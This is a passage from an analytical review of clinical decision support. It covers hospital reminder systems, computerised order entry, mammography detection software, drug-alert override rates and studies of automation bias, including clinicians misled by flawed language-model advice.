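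By 1998, HELP ran in nine hospitals of the same company, with more than 2,000 beds, and in five others. In a survey in the early 1990s, 246 physicians and 374 nurses at LDS Hospital rated access to patient data and alerts highly, and they did not feel that the system reduced their power to decide. (Fewer than four in ten of the nurses replied, so the unhappy ones may be missing.)

One of the best-known uses was a reminder to give antibiotics before surgery. The share of suitable patients who received them as recommended rose from 40% to 58%, and wound infections fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. The reminder cannot have caused the whole drop, so other improvements or chance must also have contributed. Even if antibiotics prevented every infection in patients who received them as recommended, reducing the share who did not from 60% to 42% would have cut infections by only 30%, to about 1.3%, assuming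 the two groups were otherwise at similar risk.

The hospital later made a simpler and more effective change by printing the reminder on the surgical schedule, which the staff read anyway. By 1994, compliance was 99.1%.

### Forgetting, not ignorance

Clement McDonald, a physician at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, thought such reminders work because doctors usually know what to do but have too much to keep track of. In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, McDonald (1976) argued that this overload is the main reason doctors miss things. For example, a doctor who prescribes a diuretic knows that it can lower the patient's potassium, but may forget to order the test in a busy clinic.

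His experiment used 390 rules. Before each visit, the computer checked the patient's record against them and printed any reminders on a report for the doctor. One group of residents received reminders for about two months while another did not, and then the groups swapped. Doctors carried out the suggested actions about twice as often when they had the reminders. Paul Tang notes in his 1999 *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* that this was true at every level of training and for all three types of suggestion: asking about a symptom or examining the patient, ordering a test, and changing a treatment.

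If ignorance were the problem, more experienced doctors should have needed the reminders less, and teaching should have helped. McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, tested whether teaching helped by adding references to supporting medical articles. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and the doctors did not read the articles, even though copies were available on the spot.

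Doctors in the Stanford survey put explanations first when asked about imaginary programs, but doctors using a real program ignored the supporting evidence it supplied. The two results are compatible if explanations matter mostly for advice that surprises the doctor, such as an unexpected diagnosis, and less for routine advice, such as a reminder to check potassium.

*Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) provides the strongest evidence for McDonald's theory. It reports a larger, two-year trial covering 12,467 patients and 1,490 rules. Residents who received reminders acted on 49% of the occasions when the rules called for action, compared with 29% for residents who did not. The researchers also asked the residents what they intended to do in such situations. These intentions predicted behaviour only among residents who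 received reminders, which suggests that the reminders helped doctors do what they already meant to do.

But the doctors still did not act on 51% of the occasions, so overload does not fully explain their inaction. Some of those decisions must have been right, because a rule covers only part of the patient's situation, but the trial's headline figures cannot show how many were.

Tang suggests that doctors accepted these reminders easily because the rules matched their own intentions. Reminders therefore help with tasks that doctors agree on and forget, but they don't help a doctor who can't work out what is wrong with the patient, the problem INTERNIST-1 tried to solve.

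### Drug orders

Decision support became part of hospital work most dependably through computerised order entry, in which doctors write their orders on a computer. Doctors have to order drugs anyway, and the computer can check the dose, the patient's allergies and other drugs before the order is sent. Order entry also guarantees that orders are complete and legible, which helps even if the system contains no medical rules.

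Bates and colleagues evaluated such a system at a large hospital in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998). They counted serious medication errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. On the same six units, these fell by 55% after the system arrived:

| Per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that harmed the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 |
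| Errors that could have caused harm but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in the second row. Errors that caused harm fell by 17%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). An additional programme that changed the pharmacists' role brought no further benefit. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital during those months could also have affected the results.

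Doctors did not always welcome order entry. Even hospitals with advanced systems needed extensive training, pressure from administrators and the support of senior clinicians to get doctors to use it. Users' satisfaction depended more on how easy and fast the system was to use than on the features meant to improve care.

### Sharing one decision at a time

HELP and the Indianapolis system had each taken years of local work, and neither could simply lend its rules to another hospital. Between 1989 and 1993, Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York and IBM developed Arden Syntax, a standard way of writing such rules. Its unit is the medical logic module, a short text file containing what the computer needs for a single decision. The most important parts are

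- the data to fetch from the record, such as the latest potassium result
- the event that triggers the module
- the logic, which concludes "true" or "false"
- the action, usually a message to a clinician.

Other parts of the module record who wrote it, who is responsible for it locally, when someone last updated it and which publications support it. This made it easier to assign maintenance, one of the jobs the MYCIN project had left undone.

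Three modules at Columbia-Presbyterian dealt with digoxin, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms when potassium is low. One ran when the pharmacy stored an order for digoxin, another when the laboratory stored a potassium result, and the third when the laboratory stored a digoxin level. Any of these events can reveal the danger, so one trigger would not have been enough.

Arden Syntax modules proved harder to share than the design suggests, because each hospital stores its data under different names. The logic is the same everywhere, but the local names go in curly braces, and a hospital that imports a module has to rewrite everything inside them, which programmers call the curly braces problem.

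A module's message, like other alerts, does not show how sure the module's author was. Later studies of overrides found that doctors who receive many such messages dismiss most of them.

### Who wanted the systems?

A doctor could choose not to use QMR. By the 2000s, hospitals and governments made most decisions about clinical software, and their reasons sometimes differed from those of doctors.

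Safety was one reason some systems were adopted. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. Computerised ordering was an obvious response, and the Boston results of the previous year supported it, although the evidence that it reduced injuries was much weaker than the evidence that it reduced errors.

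Money had a larger measurable effect. A US law of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors for "meaningful use" of electronic records, worth up to $44,000 per doctor through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. At first, they had to enter drug orders by computer, turn on checks for drug interactions and allergies, and use at least one decision support rule to qualify. US government figures show that the share of general hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that could receive the payments with hospitals that could not. Adoption accelerated far more among the eligible hospitals, so the payments probably caused much of the rise. However, a hospital could collect them whether or not its decision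 support alerts were any good.

Billing is another reason to install the systems that decision support depends on. Even HELP sent its record of drugs and procedures to the accounting department once a day. Staff shortages also encourage adoption, but they favour software that saves clinicians' time over software that improves their decisions. McDonald made a similar argument in the 1970s, when he described primary care doctors' time as saturated.

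### Payment ahead of evidence: mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms became far more widely used than the evidence justified. The software marks areas of a breast X-ray that might be cancer. The radiologist is supposed to read the image first, then look at the marks and reconsider. US regulators approved the first system in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use a few years later, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

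*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without breast cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

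*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was nearly identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. These results answer much of the objection that defenders of CAD could raise to the earlier study, that it covered older film mammograms and radiologists who were new to the software.

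Among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. They may have searched less carefully when the software marked nothing, which would be an omission error, but the data do not show what they were thinking. Neither study assigned facilities or patients to CAD at random. Still, the two studies together covered more than a million mammograms, so they should have detected a large benefit if there was one. By then, Medicare had been paying for CAD for years.

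These results concern software from before deep learning, so they are of little use for judging the accuracy of current programs, but the pattern of adoption is less dated. Hundreds of US hospitals later used the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool supplied with their record software, before outsiders had published a proper test of it. Fear of liability may also encourage doctors to use a tool before it has been properly tested, if they expect to have to explain in court why they didn't use it.

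### What the trials add up to

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. Most of the trials tested advice built into record or ordering systems. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 17. The results varied widely, with gains of 10 to 62 points in the most successful quarter of the trials. The reviewers could explain little of this variation, although gains were larger where fewer patients had already been receiving the recommended care.

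Only 30 of the trials reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached their target blood pressure. There the median improvement was 0.3 points.

This gap arises partly because reminders change treatment for only a small share of patients, and the treatment prevents a bad outcome in only a few of those. If a drug reduces a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 4%, and reminders get it to an extra 5.8% of patients, they prevent about six strokes a year for every 10,000 patients, far too few for an ordinary trial to detect. This explains the 0.3 figure less well, because a prescription affects blood pressure much more directly than it affects strokes. Some of the recommended actions probably do little for the patients who would otherwise have missed them.

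### The return of the consultation program

Like the programs that hospitals abandoned, language models require the doctor to decide to consult them, and often to type in the case. They take less effort to use than INTERNIST-1 did, because they accept ordinary sentences and answer in seconds on a phone.

Doctors took up generative AI tools quickly, often without waiting for their employers. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, an early 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Blease and colleagues, found that 20% had used such tools in their clinical work. Among the users who described their use, 29% wrote documents after appointments and 28% asked for possible diagnoses. In the United States, the American Medical Association found that 66% of physicians used some form of artificial intelligence in their work in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers a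 broader range of tools, including those for notes, billing codes and translation as well as advice about patients. When the association asked where such tools could help most, 57% of physicians chose reducing administrative work.

Both surveys are old for a technology that changes so quickly, and the share of users is probably higher in 2026. The reasons for adoption are similar to those for ONCOCIN, which doctors also adopted because it took over a form they had to fill in anyway.

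## How often do clinicians reject the machine's advice, and are they right to?

Drug alerts appear whether or not doctors want advice, and doctors dismiss most of them. In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They overrode only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings. But in one of the studies, doctors overrode high-severity interaction alerts about as often as low-severity ones (89% and 85%).

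The rates have hardly changed since. Across 34 later studies from Asia, Europe and the United States, doctors overrode between 55% and 98% of alerts about drug interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports an override rate of 92% for 7,098 alerts at one hospital. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe.

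### What an override rate counts

An override rate includes both correct and incorrect dismissals, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians are wrong to reject advice. Most alerts about rare dangers will be false alarms even if the software is good.

Suppose doctors write 10,000 drug orders and 1% of them are dangerous. The software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
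|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

The alert fires 1,080 times and is right only 90 times, or about 8%, because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1.

A doctor with perfect judgement would dismiss the 990 false alarms and no others, for an override rate of 92%. A doctor who dismissed 92% of the alerts at random would have the same rate but would let through more than 80 of the 90 dangerous orders. A doctor who obeyed every alert would have an override rate of zero but would change 990 orders that were fine.

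Van der Sijs and colleagues mention others who proposed, without explaining why, that override rates should not exceed 40%. In this example, doctors could meet that target only by accepting at least 648 alerts, of which at least 558 would be false.

Raising the software's sensitivity to 99% would catch nine more dangerous orders but barely change the share of alerts that are right, which would be only 9%. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut false alarms from 990 to 99, and 48% of alerts would be right.

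### Were the overrides right?

In real hospitals, someone has to judge whether each override was right. Van der Sijs and colleagues distinguish an appropriate alert, which is correct for the patient, from a useful one. In two of the studies they reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives. Most alerts were therefore correct, yet when physicians in one of these studies overrode a valid alert, reviewers agreed with them 95.6% of the time. Two drugs may really interact, but the patient may have taken them together before without trouble, or the doctor may have no good alternative and plan to watch for side effects.

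Karen Nanji and colleagues first studied outpatients, whose doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The researchers set criteria for when overriding each type of alert was appropriate and used them to review patients' charts for 600 overrides. On average, they judged 53% of the overrides appropriate.

That average covers large differences between types of alert. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. But 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. The override rates alone would have made the two types of alert look equally bad.

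A second study, published in 2018, followed a 793-bed teaching hospital for three years. Clinicians there overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of all the overrides that the researchers assessed were appropriate, but again the type mattered:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
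| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Doctors were therefore nearly always right to dismiss some kinds of alert and nearly always wrong to dismiss others. The kidney result is the most worrying because alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function may improve patients' outcomes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, singles them out as having compelling evidence of this benefit, although that evidence comes from one study.

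The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a note from the US government's patient safety site, notes that the hospital used an older system built in-house. Reviewers also work from the chart, which may omit something the doctor knew.

Pharmacists at the large teaching hospital were more lenient. They recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, although all the alerts were supposed to be very severe. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, even though they had overridden the original alerts.

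Few overrides lead to preventable harm. In three early studies, patients had adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. But clinicians in Nanji's second study overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. If 0.8% of those overrides had led to preventable harm, there would have been about 2,700 cases.

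### How false alarms become a habit

Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of why doctors override alerts and found that alert fatigue was the most important reason. In the example of 10,000 orders, a doctor sees 11 false alarms for every true one, and the chance that 20 alerts in a row are all false is roughly one in six. Doctors also rarely learn that they were wrong to dismiss an alert, because most of these mistakes do no visible harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

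In a survey cited by van der Sijs and colleagues, 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. In another study, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% over five years. Fatigue would produce such a rise, but so would an increase in irrelevant alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and had higher override rates than nurses who got fewer than ten. Busier wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

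Of 22 systematic reviews of alert fatigue published up to 2024, only one defined it in a measurable way. Most relied on the number of alerts and the override rate.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore alerts altogether depends partly on how common dangerous orders are. If reading an alert takes 30 seconds, the 1,080 alerts in the example take nine hours, or six minutes for each dangerous order caught, which seems well worth it. But if only one order in 1,000 were dangerous, the software would issue 1,008 alerts to catch nine dangerous orders, and catching each one would take almost an hour of reading.

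### Making dismissal difficult

If doctors dismiss important warnings too easily, a hospital could make dismissal harder. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested this at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They chose the warning against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely, and Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that had been shown to matter.

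The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The new alert, "nearly" a hard stop, blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the usual-practice group.

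The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that withholding it from the other patients would be unethical.

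Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, which might be acceptable in exchange for preventing serious bleeding. But the trial's measure of success could not show whether it was, because it counted giving up on a necessary drug as a success, just like avoiding a dangerous combination. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

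### Fewer alerts, or better ones

A less drastic remedy is to make only the most dangerous orders hard to place. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a hospital that sorts its alerts into three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
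| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

The top figure is weak evidence that doctors agreed with the alerts, because a mandatory alert is meant to stop the prescription. The bottom figure, for reminders, is more useful. Doctors ignored about 51,600 reminders, and if the hospital switched off the whole level, it would lose 517 interceptions. The share of alerts that led to an interception would then rise from 33% to 56% with no change in doctors' behavior. Whether that is an improvement depends on which prescriptions were intercepted in those 517 cases.

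Some alerts are broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt to check the home medications of patients being admitted to hospital, which also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. At the large teaching hospital, a single pairing of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the very severe alerts. The software there looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored patient details such as heart-rhythm measurements. Fixing a few rules like these could prevent many interruptions.

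Machine-learning filters learn from past prescriptions which orders are unusual for a given patient. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested one called MedGuard on 438,596 prescriptions. It issued alerts for 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts, far more than is usual for rule-based systems. However, MedGuard also flags prescriptions with no matching diagnosis in the record, and a doctor can accept such an alert by adding the diagnosis, without changing the patient's treatment. The study had no comparison group.

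Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a similar product, MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a favourable set of case studies from 2026, reports that MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old system and led to over eight times as many changes to prescriptions. The second figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell by about 92%, and the benefit depends on how many of the lost changes mattered.

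Other filters learn from each doctor's responses and hide the alerts that doctor tends to dismiss. These filters treat every dismissal as correct, so in Nanji's hospital they would have learned to hide the kidney warnings, which doctors were nearly always wrong to dismiss. The 2026 review of nursing and prescribing found that only single-site studies had shown tiered alerts, compulsory explanations for overrides and machine-learning filters to be feasible.

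### When doctors stop opening the program

Doctors can also reject advice by never asking for it, and override rates don't include these cases. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, gives a second-hand account of a four-week trial in a busy emergency department. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units. Only one unit had the program, SHAKED, which combined several language models.

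Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the program by 28%. A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would therefore have about a 22% chance five hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline over four weeks to fatigue, but tiredness within a shift cannot by itself explain it, because doctors begin each new shift rested. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned where the program was worth using, since a clinically appropriate answer can still tell them nothing new. They were much more likely to use it when consulting radiology, for example.

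### Why agreement is a poor measure of safety

Doctors can override a program's advice often without being careless, and a high rate of agreement does not prove that they are safe. Suppose a program gives advice on 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. A careful doctor who accepts only the correct advice agrees with the program 70% of the time. If the developers improve the program so that it is right about 90 patients, the same doctor's agreement rises to 90%, and patients benefit.

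Agreement could also reach 90% with the original program if the doctor stopped checking most of the advice and accepted 20 of the 30 wrong answers along with the 70 correct ones. A hospital that tracked only agreement would see the same rise in both cases.

In one experiment, physicians were more likely to accept a language model's answer, right or wrong, when they thought its cited sources supported it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions, saw the model's answer with its sources, and judged whether the sources supported it. Those who had disagreed with a correct answer adopted it 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time when they didn't. Physicians resisted wrong answers 35% of the time when they saw support and 92% of the time when they didn't. The citations may not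 have caused all of this, since a physician who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it.

To find out when clinicians are right to accept advice, a hospital has to check a sample of the advice they accepted as well as the advice they dismissed. Nanji and colleagues assessed only the overrides, so their figures leave out cases where a doctor cancelled a necessary drug because of an alert.

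## When the machine is wrong, how often do clinicians follow it?

Hospital records show which advice doctors accepted, but rarely whether it was right. Researchers who study automation bias therefore deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it. The share has ranged from about a quarter to about two thirds, depending on the task. The lowest figure comes from ordinary practice, not an experiment.

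### Separating the bias from ordinary mistakes

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. By 2012 there was enough work on clinical software for Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt to publish a systematic review of how often the bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it.

A doctor who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have been wrong anyway, so researchers need to know how doctors do without the advice. They can have doctors handle some cases without it or, as in many studies of reliance, ask for an answer before showing it. Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice about which drug to prescribe made a significant number of general practitioners switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. Asking first shows the damage directly but may understate it, because doctors who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, and in practice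 the advice often comes first.

The advice must also be clearly wrong, which is hard to arrange. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing an AI program's recommendation. This figure covers both safe and unsafe recommendations, so it measures how often the advice influenced prescriptions, and many of the changes may have been improvements. The physicians' first prescriptions for the same patient also varied widely, and when experts disagree that much, few doses are clearly wrong.

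Researchers need to count commission errors and omission errors separately, because a program's false alarms and its failures to warn of real danger may mislead the same doctor to very different degrees.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

David Lyell and his colleagues met all these requirements in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated ordering system. Each patient's list contained one order that was dangerous under any circumstances, and the other drugs were safe. Three cases came with no alerts and three with correct alerts. In the remaining three, the software failed to warn about the dangerous order and warned about a safe drug instead.

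| Software | Cases where the student missed the dangerous order | Cases where the student left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The cases without alerts provide a baseline for the last row. Students missed 78% of the dangerous orders when the software was faulty and 49% with no software, so the faulty software accounts for about 29 percentage points. False alerts had a larger effect. Students rarely left out a safe drug on their own, but a false alert raised that rate by 57 percentage points.

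Lyell and his colleagues had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong. The students were told to always check the alerts against the system's built-in drug reference, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. The alert linked to the reference.

The design may have inflated the omission errors, because the faulty software always made both mistakes in the same case. A student who removed the safe drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Software that only failed to warn might have done less harm. The participants were also students, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair.

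### Hearts, breasts and skin

Electrocardiograph machines have long printed a suggested diagnosis alongside the heartbeat tracing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) cites a study of these suggested diagnoses by Tsai and colleagues as an example of clinicians who accept the machine's answer and stop looking for other evidence.

*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of patients whom the computer wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were given unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. Some of these clinicians might have misread the tracing without the computer's help, so a quarter is probably an upper limit on how often the computer misled them in these cases.

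The most quoted experiment is on mammograms. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the program's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

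| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

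These numbers do not measure how often radiologists will be misled at work. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using an AI program. Nearly a third of the last 40 were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also rated no images unaided, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers between right and wrong suggestions combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of help from a right one. Because the scale has several categories, a radiologist who chose a wrong rating did not necessarily choose the suggested one.

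Taib and colleagues made the missing comparison in a 2026 study that Sánchez also describes. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms both with and without AI prompts while a camera tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Earlier experiments with older detection software had also found such omission errors. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The sample of readers was very small, and, as in the Dratsch experiment, the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

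Wrong advice can also make a doctor more confident. In the 2021 pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI results. In everyday cases, where the AI was right, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. Where it was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct treatment plans by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

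### Wrong answers from a language model

A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but a language model's diagnosis comes with an argument that takes longer to check. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial of how 44 physicians in Pakistan handled errors in a language model's diagnoses. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

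Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and read ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

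Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

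Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors in the advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. Part of that gap comes from the benefit of the good advice that the comparison group received, so the trial cannot show how far the flawed advice lowered physicians' performance below their unaided level.

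The study also included no untrained physicians. As Sánchez points out, this means training did not prevent the problem but may have reduced it. ChatGPT-4o is an old model by 2026, but that matters less here than in most studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Other researchers have studied errors that a model made on its own. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians five cases each of rare blood diseases. The physicians made a diagnosis, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and revised it again after reading the model's reasoning. The less experienced physicians improved significantly, but the specialists did not. When the model's list omitted the right disease, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or became worse. Only the answers that became worse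 are evidence of automation bias, because a list without the right disease is unlikely to correct a wrong answer.

### Sixty chances to notice

In most of these experiments, participants never learned whether the advice had been right. But in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians the outcome after every decision so that they could find the program's error themselves.

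The physicians, recruited online, had to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, half of whom an AI program had supposedly labelled as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

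At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each type of patient. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference the drug made to the recovery rate, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
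| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Seeing 60 outcomes didn't correct the physicians because their own decisions had made the evidence seem to agree with the labels. With the useless drug, the average physician treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom 16 recovered, and 11 others, of whom eight recovered. A physician who remembered only the number of successes would have counted twice as many in the first group. The recovery rate was the same in both groups and among untreated patients, but noticing this required paying attention to the untreated patients too. This explanation fits the data fairly well, since physicians who gave the useless drug to more patients also rated it as more effective, for both labels.

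The ratings may be slightly less bad than they look, because some physicians may have thought the question asked for the percentage of treated patients who recovered. That was 70 in both experiments, close to the ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients. But even on that reading, the ratings for the two labels should have been equal.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels could have been sensible. The disease was fictitious, so the physicians had no knowledge of their own to check the program against, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the early decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, in which the physicians judged the drug's effect after seeing all the evidence.

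The experiments do not show that physicians made these mistakes because the labels were credited to AI. Every physician was told the labels came from AI, so there was no comparison group, and members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that did not credit the labels to AI.

### Why do they follow it?

When clinicians follow wrong advice from a program, researchers most often blame workload, the difficulty of checking the advice, trust built up while the program was right, and inexperience. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

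Heavy workload is the most popular explanation but has surprisingly little support in these experiments. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* holds that people are least likely to catch a program's errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift. Lyell and his colleagues tested something similar by interrupting students with a dose calculation in some cases and giving them eight drugs to prescribe instead of three in others. Neither change made a significant difference to the errors students made with faulty alerts, and most of the small differences were the opposite of what the workload explanation predicts. However, the study was designed to detect effects of 25 points and could have missed a modest one, and a single interruption is much less demanding than a night in an emergency department.

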